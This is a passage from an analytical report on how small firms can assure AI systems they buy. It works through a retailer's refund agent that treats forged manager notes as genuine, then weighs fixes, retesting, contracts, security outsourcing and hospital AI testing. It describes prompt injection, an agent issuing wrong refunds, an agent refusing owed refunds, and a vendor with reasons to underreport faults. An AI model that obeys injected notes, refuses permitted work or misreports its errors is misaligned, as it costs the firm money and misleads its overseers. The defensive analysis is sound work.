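Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) gives half-lives for high-risk findings of 10 days for the fastest tenth of clients and 249 days for the slowest tenth. If a firm repairs flaws at a steady pace, the share still open after *t* days with a half-life of *h* days is

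share open = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The average flaw then stays open for *h* / ln 2 days, about 1.44 times the half-life. The retailer's wrong refunds cost it about £50 a day, so the table below also gives the expected loss from a flaw with that daily cost.

| Clients | Half-life | Still open after 90 days | Average time open | Expected loss at £50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth | 10 days | 0.2% | 14 days | £720 |
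| Software industry | 38 days | 19% | 55 days | £2,700 |
| Retail | 84 days | 48% | 121 days | £6,100 |
| Slowest tenth | 249 days | 78% | 359 days | £18,000 |

The steady pace is a simplification. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* describes a long tail of slow-to-fix flaws across more than 500 organisations, and Cobalt's older data show the same pattern. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* gives a half-life of 104 days for serious findings. At a steady pace, less than 1% would remain open after two years, yet clients had fixed only 69% of the serious findings in that data. Some of the unfixed findings were recent, but the formula is probably too optimistic beyond the first few months. AI findings could be worse. If 62% of them stayed open for good, clients would never fix half, so there would be no half-life.

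Cyentia Institute's *High Performance in a High-Risk Environment* found fast and slow clients at every level of risk, measured by the share of findings that testers rated high-risk, so the fast clients didn't simply start with less serious problems. All of the clients had bought tests from the same company, and their results should have been much closer together if bought testing could replace a firm's own competence. The spread fits the view that testing and competence are complements, though budgets and the age of a client's software could explain part of it.

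Cobalt reports that firms with a continuous testing programme closed 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% at firms that test mainly for compliance. Cobalt credits continuous testing for the difference, but it sells that service, and well-organised firms are more likely to choose it.

### Repairs that don't require a new model

The retailer has six ways to deal with the forged note without retraining anything.

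| Repair | What the shop would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Have ordinary code reject refunds with no recorded return or above £50 | Some customers with valid claims must wait for staff |
| Human approval | Send those rejected refunds to an employee | Employees may approve them without looking |
| Filters | Block messages that claim to come from the manager | Some forgeries get through, and some honest messages don't |
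| Changed data | Delete the policy line that lets managers grant exceptions | The model may still believe a forged note |
| Switching supplier | Buy an agent built on another model | The new model may have the same weakness |
| Withdrawal | Let the agent collect the details but have staff decide every refund | Slower refunds and more staff time |

Narrower permissions are the best place to start because they work even when the model is fooled. In one of Cobalt's case studies, a financial analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data but released it when a tester worked up to the request in steps. The recommended fixes included finer permissions for each tool the model could use. At the shop, the contractor can put the checks in the connection to the order database. The £50 limit has to cover the total refunded on an order, or the agent could still refund £180 in four payments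 of £45.

Staff can then approve or reject the exceptions. If 100 refunds a month fail the checks and each takes three minutes, staff will spend five hours a month reviewing them. They need to see the order record itself, because the agent's summary may repeat the forged claim.

Filters are more controversial. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, rejects the idea that a safeguard that works 99% of the time is good enough. Properly written database queries stop SQL injection completely, and Willison thinks it reasonable to expect the same of any security fix. If a filter stops 99% of forged notes and attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of conversations would also annoy 100 customers a month. Filters can still be useful alongside a £50 limit, because one successful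 forged note then costs the shop little, but they shouldn't be the only defence.

Changing the data works better against leaks than against forged notes. An agent can't reveal an address it can't read, but deleting a line about managers' exceptions only makes the forged note less believable.

Switching suppliers is expensive and may achieve little if the NCSC is right that all language models share the weakness. The shop could test a new agent on the 20 forged notes before signing a contract, but an agent that falls for 3% of such notes would still pass all 20 about 54% of the time.

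Switching off automatic refunds until the other repairs are in place might save the shop money. Staff would need about 50 hours a month to decide 1,000 refund requests at three minutes each. At an assumed £16 an hour, that would cost £800, compared with £1,500 for wrong refunds. The shop would be better off only if staff make few mistakes of their own.

The contractor could probably add the permission checks in a day or two, and the manager could send the finding to the vendor at the same time. The model would still treat forged notes as genuine, so the shop's records should describe the loss as limited and the flaw as unfixed. That distinction will matter if someone later proposes raising the limit to £200.

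### Retesting and watching for the fault's return

Some repairs are easier to test than others. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that security tests designed for predictable software fail on AI. The new checks in the refund connection, however, are ordinary code and give the same result every time, so the contractor can test them with a few direct requests, such as refunds of £50 and £50.01, two refunds of £30 on one order, and a refund with no recorded return.

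A repair that relies on the model's behaviour, such as a new sentence in the agent's instructions, needs many more retests. For the forged note, ten failed repeats of the attack would be decent evidence that the repair works. The contractor should also send some genuine refund requests, in case the agent has started refusing those.

The manager should see the retest results before closing the finding, because someone who hears only that a problem is "sorted" can easily believe it is fixed when it isn't. In Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), 57% of senior executives believed that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the security staff who did the work agreed.

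The contractor can then rerun the forged notes every month and after every known change. The refund connection should also record each payment it rejects, so that the shop finds out about a problem before it loses much money. If rejections rise from five a week to 50, customers may have discovered a new trick, or a model update may have made the agent easier to fool.

### What has to stay in house

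An outside firm can reproduce an attack, write the checks and run the retest. The retailer can't hand over every step, though, because some require knowledge of the shop or authority over it.

The system needs a named owner, who receives the report and decides which customers may have to wait so that the shop can reduce fraud. The operations manager is the obvious choice, with a deputy to cover holidays. The contractor may advise on that decision but may not make it.

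The owner needs an inventory of each AI system, its version and underlying model, the tools and data it can access, and who can change each part. For the retailer, this could be a single page. Without it, the manager might spend a week finding out who controls the refund connection. The inventory should include tools that employees have adopted on their own. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 19% of organisations reported an AI security incident, and Cobalt traces 44% of those incidents to unapproved AI use.

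Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off without calling a meeting. The shop can delegate this to software by writing a rule in advance, such as suspending refunds whenever the total passes £300 in an hour. That limit is well above the £42 or so an hour the agent would pay out if it approved all 1,000 monthly requests at an average of £30. The rule would stop a sudden failure at night, but the present 50 wrong refunds a month would never trigger it because they amount to only about £2 an hour.

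Slow losses of that kind are one reason to keep a log of failures. Each entry needs the date, the conversation, the amount, the suspected cause, the repair and the retest result. Customer-service staff are best placed to keep it because complaints reach them first. The log should belong to the shop, since a tester or vendor may take its records away when the contract ends.

Finally, someone at the retailer has to be able to read the report. For the forged note, they need to find the version tested, the number of attempts, the proof that money moved and the part of the system that needs to change. The manager could probably learn this in a day by going through one report with the tester. Designing the attack takes far more skill, and the retailer can keep paying a tester to do it.

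Apart from incidents, these tasks might take half a day a month. They require much less skill than testing does, but if nobody does them, even an excellent report may lead to no repairs.

### Contract terms that make repairs possible

Cobalt advises firms to define in their contracts who is responsible for the security of AI components and what each side must do in an incident. But 86% of organisations in Cobalt's survey deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). The terms below would suit the retailer, though the time limits are only suggestions.

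| Contract with | Term | What it allows the shop to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Raw results, including transcripts, payment records and reusable test cases | Reproduce each finding and rerun it later |
| Tester | One retest within 90 days, included in the price | Confirm repairs that take the vendor weeks |
| Tester | An hour's call to explain the report | Rank the findings by what they could cost |
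| Vendor | Permission to test, and access to complete logs | Look for faults without breaching the contract |
| Vendor | Two weeks' notice of model changes, with the old version available meanwhile | Run its tests before customers meet the new model |
| Vendor | A written answer to serious findings within five working days | Decide quickly whether to wait or work around the fault |
| Vendor | A right to leave without penalty if a serious finding stays open for 60 days | Switch supplier when nothing else works |

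The length of the retest period matters. Cobalt's clients typically took 36 days to fix a serious AI flaw, so a free retest offer that lasted only 30 days would expire too early for more than half of the serious flaws they fixed.

A 40-person shop can't expect a large vendor to accept all of these terms, so it should save its bargaining power for the ones it can't replace. If the vendor won't give notice of model changes, the contractor can rerun the forged notes every week and look for a difference. If the vendor is slow to answer, the shop can lower the refund limit itself. But it has no good substitute for permission to test or for complete logs. If the vendor refuses both, the shop has to trust the agent with its money without being able to check where the money goes.

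## Evidence from outsourced security on buying versus building competence

Small firms paid outsiders to protect their computers long before anyone sold AI assurance. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether the kitchenware retailer can buy the competence it lacks.

### Scale against absorptive capacity

Specialists can spread the cost of staff across many clients. Watching a system around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed £50,000 each, they would cost the retailer £250,000 a year. A provider that shared them among 100 clients would need only £2,500 a year from each to cover that cost.

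A provider also sees more attacks. If a new trick hits one shop in 50 each year, a single shop could go decades without seeing it. A provider with 200 such clients would expect four cases in the first year and could warn the rest. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2017), in *Sourcing Information Security Operations*, give lower costs and better security as the usual motives for outsourcing security.

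The opposing argument comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who in 1990 set out the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so companies do their own research partly to understand other people's. A firm that knows nothing about a field may not notice what it is missing. For the retailer, this would mean choosing the wrong tester, asking for the wrong tests and misreading the report.

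In the formula *F* = *bB* + *cC* + *dBC*, *b* is the benefit of buying assurance without any in-house competence, and *d* is the extra benefit of having both. The argument from scale implies that *b* is large, while absorptive capacity implies that *d* is large.

How much a buyer needs to know probably depends on the product. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about research and development in manufacturing, where a firm has to turn other people's discoveries into something it can sell. A firm needs almost no expertise to benefit from a security update that installs itself, but it needs a great deal to act on a report that its agent "sometimes misapplies policy".

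### What the Cyber Essentials controls can stop

Cyber Essentials, the British government's certificate for basic security, comes close to a standard product. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm fills in an online assessment, a board member signs it and an assessor reviews it. The Plus version adds independent tests. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus ones in the year to March 2025. Plus holders also hold the basic certificate, so about two-thirds of certified organisations had no independent test under the scheme.

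Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, drew 200 known software flaws at random from a public list. They worked out on paper whether the five controls would stop a remote attacker from exploiting each flaw with freely available tools. They also studied the networks of four small firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific business, a web developer and a hotel business. Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, later reported that 137 of the 200 flaws applied to at least one of the four firms.

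Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, used incident reports from a managed security provider to reconstruct 45 real attacks as diagrams of linked events. They then marked where a control could have broken the chain, looking separately at the attacker's earliest steps and at the whole first phase of each attack.

| What the researchers examined | Cases | The five controls were enough | They helped, but only partly or with other measures | They did not help |
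|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled software flaws | 200 | 131 (66%) | 61 | 8 |
| Flaws that applied to at least one of the four firms | 137 | 95 (69%) | 40 | 2 |
| Real breaches, earliest steps | 45 | 25 (56%) | 19 | 1 |
| Real breaches, whole first phase | 45 | 17 (38%) | 28 | 0 |

DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites the 2015 study as evidence that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that originate on the internet. That figure includes partly mitigated vulnerabilities and covers only those that applied to the four firms in the study. In 38 of the 40 partly mitigated cases, the firm would have stayed exposed until a vendor released a patch. The study also assumed that firms applied the controls almost perfectly, and it excluded insiders, targeted attacks and social engineering, such as emails that trick staff into revealing passwords.

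In the study of software flaws, updates helped stop more flaws than any other control, but they were relevant to only 19 of the 45 real breaches. Firewalls and secure settings were each relevant to 39. Logging and monitoring, which the scheme doesn't require, were relevant to 26. Much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the choice of cases, because a list of software flaws is bound to favour updates, whereas many of the real breaches began with a deceptive email.

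The breach study has its own bias, because it contains only attacks that succeeded. If firms with all five controls in place faced 1,000 attacks and the controls stopped 950, only the other 50 would produce incident reports, and a researcher who read those 50 would think the controls were weak. Hindsight makes the controls look stronger, because it is easier to place the right control on a diagram when you already know what the attacker did. Neither study can therefore show what share of attacks a certified firm would avoid, but together they are decent evidence that cheap, standard measures block many common attacks at the start.

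### What the government's evaluation measured

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the holders, 82% were confident the controls protected them against common threats and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. But the organisations without certificates rated their understanding and confidence about as highly. DSIT may be right to suspect that they were overconfident, but certificate holders could be too.

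The evaluators did not compare how often attacks succeeded, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them. They considered surveying organisations before and after certification, which would have been more informative, but chose a comparison they could finish sooner. They could not match the certified and uncertified groups in detail. Certification companies passed the survey to their own clients, while interviewers telephoned 8,845 uncertified organisations, of which 491 took part. One of the most common reasons for refusing was that the organisation outsourced its IT and did not feel confident enough to discuss security, so the survey missed some of the organisations most like the retailer.

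Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. If they were right, the controls may work well while the certificate adds little. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 University of Strathclyde thesis, concluded that neither version of the certificate could serve as an independent measure of assurance. Its evidence was a survey of large organisations, a review of the scheme's questions and tests, and an interview with a former assessor, so it is less informative about a 40-person company.

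The evaluation is more useful on how small firms learn. Of the holders, 76% had taken precautions beyond the five controls, and ten of the 33 interviewed received regular advice from the company that certified them. At Kirbys, a small law firm in Harrogate, a director heard about the scheme in a free webinar, discussed it with the outside IT provider and decided to strengthen the firm's defences. The director needed only modest absorptive capacity, enough to see why the webinar mattered but not to configure a firewall. This fits the view that bought expertise and in-house knowledge are complements. However, DSIT chose the case to show success, so we can't tell from it how often similar conversations change nothing.

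### Why certified firms make fewer insurance claims

The most striking evidence for the scheme comes from insurance. Certified British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can opt in to a free cyber policy worth £25,000, provided the certificate covers the whole organisation. DSIT quotes an NCSC figure, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. By November 2024 the figure had risen to 92%, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance. The article attributes the data to the provider of the free policy.

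Feryal Clark, then cyber security minister, used the 92% figure in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme works. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, describes the organisations making fewer claims as those with the "controls in place". But the figure compares organisations with and without a certificate. Some uncertified firms have all the controls, and some certified ones may have let theirs lapse.

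Self-selection could produce most of the gap. Suppose careful firms make two claims a year per 1,000 firms and careless ones make 20. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the expected claims per 1,000 firms are

certified: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9

uncertified: 0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 20 = 16.4

Certified firms would then make 82% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. If the certificate also prevented half of their claims, they would make 91% fewer. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell whether the scheme was useless or had halved successful attacks.

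A tenfold difference between careful and careless firms is a strong assumption, and the controls do block common attacks on paper, so certification probably prevents some claims. But the size of the gap is doubtful for other reasons. Anne W gives no number of claims and does not describe the uncertified group. If those firms bought the policy, they may have expected trouble, whereas certified firms got it free. Some certified firms also told DSIT's interviewers that they already had larger policies elsewhere, and they would probably claim on those instead.

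An insurer could test the scheme's effect better with data it may already hold. Among certificate holders, 35% first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, not because they were unusually careful. If claims from these firms fell more after certification than claims from similar firms without such contracts, the scheme would deserve much of the credit.

### Hospitals that adopted security in substance or in form

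Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied breaches directly. They followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches. They also counted how many security technologies from a list, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital had. They theorized that some hospitals adopt technology substantively, by building it into daily work, while others adopt it symbolically, to satisfy regulators and the public. For example, a hospital that buys a monitoring system but never trains anyone to read the alerts has adopted it symbolically.

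Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. In the group they labelled symbolic, more security technology was associated with a steeply rising risk. In the group they labelled substantive, the risk rose at first and then stayed roughly flat. By 2013, a symbolic hospital's estimated chance of a breach that year was 38 percentage points higher than a substantive hospital's.

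This looks like strong support for absorptive capacity, because hospitals that made the same purchases had very different results. Smaller hospitals were also more likely to be in the symbolic group. By the model's estimate, halving the number of beds raised a hospital's odds of being in that group by about 40%.

The evidence is weaker than the labels imply, because nobody observed whether staff used the technology. The researchers used a model to infer the groups from breach records, then checked whether hospitals in the symbolic group had the characteristics their theory predicted. Most did, but teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive, the opposite of the prediction. Only 2.1% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so a group whose risk was 38 percentage points higher can't have included more than about one hospital in 18. The result may apply better to a small set of troubled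 hospitals than to ordinary small ones.

The breach counts add to the doubt, because the researchers recorded a hospital chain's breach once for every hospital in the chain. A single incident could therefore add dozens of cases. For-profit hospitals had about 80 times the odds of being in the symbolic group, an effect so large that a few chains' breaches may explain much of it.

Across all the hospitals, those with more security technology reported more breaches. Earlier studies that Angst and colleagues cite had found the opposite. Hospitals with better tools may notice more of their breaches. Angst and colleagues quote an estimate that only one breach in ten comes to light. If new monitoring raised that to two in ten, a hospital's recorded breaches would double even though its patients' data was as safe as before. A deployer that starts keeping proper logs of its AI system should likewise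 expect to record more incidents, even if the system is as safe as before.

None of this research compares what happens to firms that buy assurance with what happens to otherwise identical firms that don't. The payment-card and website-seal studies found certified sites with serious flaws, but they also counted weaknesses rather than break-ins.

### Managed security and effort that nobody can see

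Certification or a yearly test checks a system at one point in time. In a managed security service, an outside provider collects a client's logs, watches them around the clock for signs of an attack, and often responds, for example by cutting an infected laptop off from the network. A test can find a weakness before an attacker does, but monitoring can detect attacks that exploit weaknesses introduced after the test.

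The difference matters most outside office hours. A monitor with permission to suspend refunds within an hour would cut the number of conversations affected by a weekend fault in the retailer's agent from more than 800 to about 14. The argument from scale is strongest here, because the shop could never employ its own night shift.

A client pays a security provider for attention but can't easily tell whether it is getting any. A month with no reported breaches may mean the provider prevented every attack or missed them all. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2013) analyses this problem mathematically. Firms usually hire one provider to both prevent and detect breaches, even though neither side can be sure when a breach has happened. The analysis found that this arrangement gives the provider a significant disincentive to put effort into detection.

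For example, suppose a breach has occurred and the contract fines the provider £3,000 for any breach that comes to light. If the provider doesn't look, somebody else has a 30% chance of noticing the breach. If the provider does look, it has an 80% chance of finding the breach, and if it misses it, somebody else still has a 30% chance of noticing.

| Contract | Expected fine if the provider doesn't look | Expected fine if it looks |
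|---|---|---|
| Fine for every breach that comes to light | £900 | £2,580 |
| Fine only if somebody else finds the breach first | £900 | £180 |

An honest search costs the provider £1,680 in extra fines under the first contract, on top of its staff's time, but saves it £720 under the second. The drawback of the second contract is that a provider that is good at detection expects to pay only £180 for a breach it could have prevented, so it has less reason to prevent one.

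Some security experts recommend hiring one company to prevent breaches and another to detect them, so that the detecting company has no failures of its own to hide. According to Cezar and colleagues, this helps with detection but creates new conflicts between the client's interests and the providers'. It also loses the benefit of having one team do both jobs, since a team that set up the firewall knows where it is weak. Separate providers can therefore do worse than a single one, and Cezar and colleagues propose a third kind of contract that improves on both.

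The client's effort is also hard to observe. Client and provider need to coordinate, but each may be unable to see what the other does, a problem economists call double moral hazard (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013, *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*). Suppose the retailer could spend £300 on training that would cut its expected losses by £500. If the provider bears half of any loss, the retailer saves only £250 and skips the training. The provider faces the same calculation over its precautions. Making the provider bear the whole loss would strengthen its incentive but remove the retailer's.

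### Which lessons carry over to AI

Security has advantages that AI assurance mostly lacks. Its public list of flaws identifies the affected products, and one vendor patch can fix the same flaw for thousands of customers. Of the 200 flaws in the 2015 sample, 63 applied to all four firms, even though they included businesses as different as a hotel and a finance company. This overlap makes a standard set of controls possible.

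The kitchenware retailer shares some of its AI faults with other shops, but the outdated returns policy in its folder is specific to this retailer. The table sorts five of the faults by how much an outsider could do about them without knowing the business.

| Fault | Could a standard checklist catch it? | Could an outside monitor notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds have no upper limit | Yes | Only after a large refund goes out |
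| Staff share an administrator password | Yes | Perhaps, from unusual logins |
| The agent believes forged notes | No, but it could require limits on the damage | Often, by searching for known tricks |
| An old returns policy sits in the folder | Only by asking whether anyone reviews the folder | No, because the refunds look normal |
| The agent refuses refunds that customers are owed | No | Not without the shop's policy and its complaints |

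A security analyst can recognise malicious software on a client's laptop without knowing what the client sells, but nobody can tell a wrong refund from a right one without knowing the shop's rules. This weakens the argument from scale. A provider could still watch the agent at night and suspend refunds if the hourly total jumped, but it could not find the 50 wrong refunds a month unless somebody at the shop had explained which refunds were wrong. Absorptive capacity probably matters more for AI than for basic security, though the scarcest knowledge may be the provider's knowledge of the shop.

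There are also fewer standard fixes for AI agents than for ordinary software. A firm with a known software flaw can usually wait for a patch and install it. There may never be a complete fix for an agent that treats forged notes as genuine, so someone has to choose between workarounds, which takes more judgement than installing a patch.

There is still a case for a cheap baseline, though a narrower one. Anne W explains that Cyber Essentials grew out of investigations of attacks on several large organisations, which showed that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attackers from getting further. The controls are still the same ten years later. A similar list for AI agents might require a cap on payments, complete logs, separate staff accounts, a tested off switch and a named owner. These requirements would stay useful through many model updates, whereas a list of known hostile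 prompts would be out of date within months. But to choose them as well as the NCSC's predecessor chose its five controls, somebody would need detailed records of real AI failures at many firms, and small deployers rarely keep any.

The warning about self-selection applies equally to AI. If an insurer announces that certified AI agents produce 90% fewer claims, the retailer should ask who the uncertified customers were and how they got their policies. The hospital study is a weaker guide because it measures symbolic adoption so indirectly. Its basic concern still seems reasonable for AI, since a vendor can switch on a monitoring dashboard in an afternoon and the shop's staff may never open it.

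The contract problem may be worse for AI. A vendor that runs the refund agent and also reports its mistakes has a reason not to look for them, just as a security provider does when it guards a network and reports its own failures. Blame is also harder to assign, because a wrong refund could come from the vendor's model or from the shop's folder. The shop should at least avoid any contract that fines the vendor for faults it reports promptly.

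The deployer can also check a monitor's effort by planting faults, as it could with a one-off assurer. Each month the IT contractor could add a few wrong refunds on made-up orders to the records the monitor reviews, then count how many the monitor reports. The operations manager would have to decide what counts as a wrong refund, but would not need to know how the monitor works.

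## Hospitals as a test of small deployers' capability

The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. Some belong to large networks that employ data scientists, while others have fewer than 25 beds and serve a remote area. Many hospitals buy the same AI tools, often from the company that supplies their electronic patient records. In its 2023 and 2024 annual surveys, the American Hospital Association asked hospitals whether they had checked those tools on their own patients' data. Hospitals reported this directly, whereas the research on hospital data breaches relied on guesses about how seriously each hospital took its security technology.

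Even a small hospital is a bigger and more careful organisation than the kitchenware retailer. If a hospital struggles to test a tool it has bought, a 40-person shop probably will too.

### Which hospitals test their models

The survey covered predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of infection or chance of missing an appointment. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, where a model works worse for some groups of patients.

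Those percentages seem to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the same survey, reports that in 2023, 63% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and another 17% had tested some or a few. The table gives the brief's figures for 2024.

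| Hospitals | Used predictive models | Users that tested all or most for accuracy | Users that tested all or most for bias | Users that monitored all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
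| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Accuracy testing varies more with health system membership than with hospital size. The gap between large and small hospitals is nine percentage points, while the gap between system members and independent hospitals is 35. A small hospital in a system can presumably use the system's experts. However, the survey accepted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so if a system tested a model only at its main hospital, every member could have answered yes.

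The gap between members and independents was 22 points in 2023. It grew mainly because members tested more. The share of independents that tested fell from 44% to 41%, but only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models at all. Of the 37% that used them, 59% did not report testing most of their models for accuracy. That is about 22% of all independent hospitals, compared with 21% of all system members. Independents have limited their exposure largely by not using models. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong said that poorly funded hospitals have "two bad choices": use tools they can't validate, or avoid AI and perhaps miss its benefits.

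Testing also varied with where hospitals got their models. About four in five hospitals that used models got at least some from their records vendor, and hospitals that built their own were more likely to test. Nong's team thinks building and testing a model require similar skills, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. But hospitals that build models also tend to have more money, which could explain both the building and the testing.

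Hospitals were less likely to test billing models than models that predict inpatients' risks. The refund agent is more like the billing tools, because its mistakes cost people money rather than harm their health. Nong considers billing tools a serious concern because sending patients to debt collectors faster "can result in really devastating financial consequences".

Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and about half of those surveyed didn't respond. The survey had no questions about what the tests found or whether anyone acted on them. In 2024, 15% of users didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy.

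*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) updated the adoption figures with answers from 2025 but did not cover testing. By then 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations. About a third had a chatbot for patients. The paper compares the 77% with 32% a year earlier, but the earlier figure counted only tools built into the patient record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double. Critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, after allowing for other differences, but the gap for generative AI was too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer small hospitals may therefore be avoiding AI's risks by not using it.

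### One sepsis model, different results

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the US, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

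Researchers then tested it on patients from outside Epic's own data. Several studies, including one that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, found that it performed poorly. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that read only one of these studies could have bought the model with confidence or thought it useless, depending on which study it read.

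Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all tuned it. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score for each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

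| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Warnings that were right | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four sites. But if Michigan had used Emory's warning threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have learned this from Emory's results.

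The last column depends partly on how quickly a hospital can run a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour without one. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (60% of the 70% the study included) and 54% at Emory.

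The number of false alarms also depends on how common sepsis is. If *s* is the model's sensitivity, *c* its specificity and *r* the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

share of warnings that are right = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

If 1.8% of patients develop sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.96, as at MetroHealth, would be right in about 22% of its warnings. At Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in 51% of its warnings. The actual figure in Oregon was 26%, because the model was worse there at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

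A buyer could not easily have predicted where the model would work well. It did better at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist centres, probably because sepsis that begins before a patient arrives is easier to spot. A small hospital might therefore get better results than a famous one. However, none of the four sites was a small independent hospital, and the study didn't measure whether the warnings saved lives.

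Better evidence doesn't always reach the people using a tool. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version, according to figures Epic gave the researchers.

### The plan for shared laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national network of laboratories, which could test AI for small hospitals that can't test it themselves. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, took up the plan and talked of about 30 laboratories. Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands* describes them as a "shared resource" to counter hospitals' unequal capacity to test AI. A hospital with no data scientists could have read a laboratory's results before buying a tool.

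Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in October 2024 CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was promising two working laboratories by the end of the year. That month, about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss basic questions: who the customers would be, who would pay, how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and how poorly funded hospitals would get the results.

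Critics had other objections. The investment firm a16z and several Republican lawmakers worried that Google, Microsoft and other large members could influence which start-ups reached the market. Developers also had intellectual property to protect, especially from laboratories at academic hospitals, many of which build their own AI tools. Some start-ups, according to one of them, shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, which gave CHAI a financial reason to be lenient.

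The Biden administration supported the idea. Two federal health officials held non-voting seats on CHAI's board until July 2024, and a deputy health secretary announced a national network that September. The Trump administration met with CHAI several times in early 2025 but publicly turned against it in October. Two senior health officials wrote that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs", and the health secretary called CHAI a "cartel".

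By then CHAI had dropped the plan. Anderson dates its collapse to early 2025 and now calls the plan a misstep, because hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring the tools they already used than about testing tools before buying them. One of the country's best-funded hospitals told Anderson that overseeing a handful of models cost it millions of dollars a year. By contrast, clients of the assurers at Partnership on AI's workshop rarely asked for monitoring. Hospitals may be ahead of other deployers simply because they have more AI in use.

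One project did resemble the original plan. In 2025 the company BeeKeeperAI began testing heart-failure models on patient data from two medical schools, in New York and Atlanta. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the company could not test how a model performs at a particular hospital.

### What exists at the end of 2026

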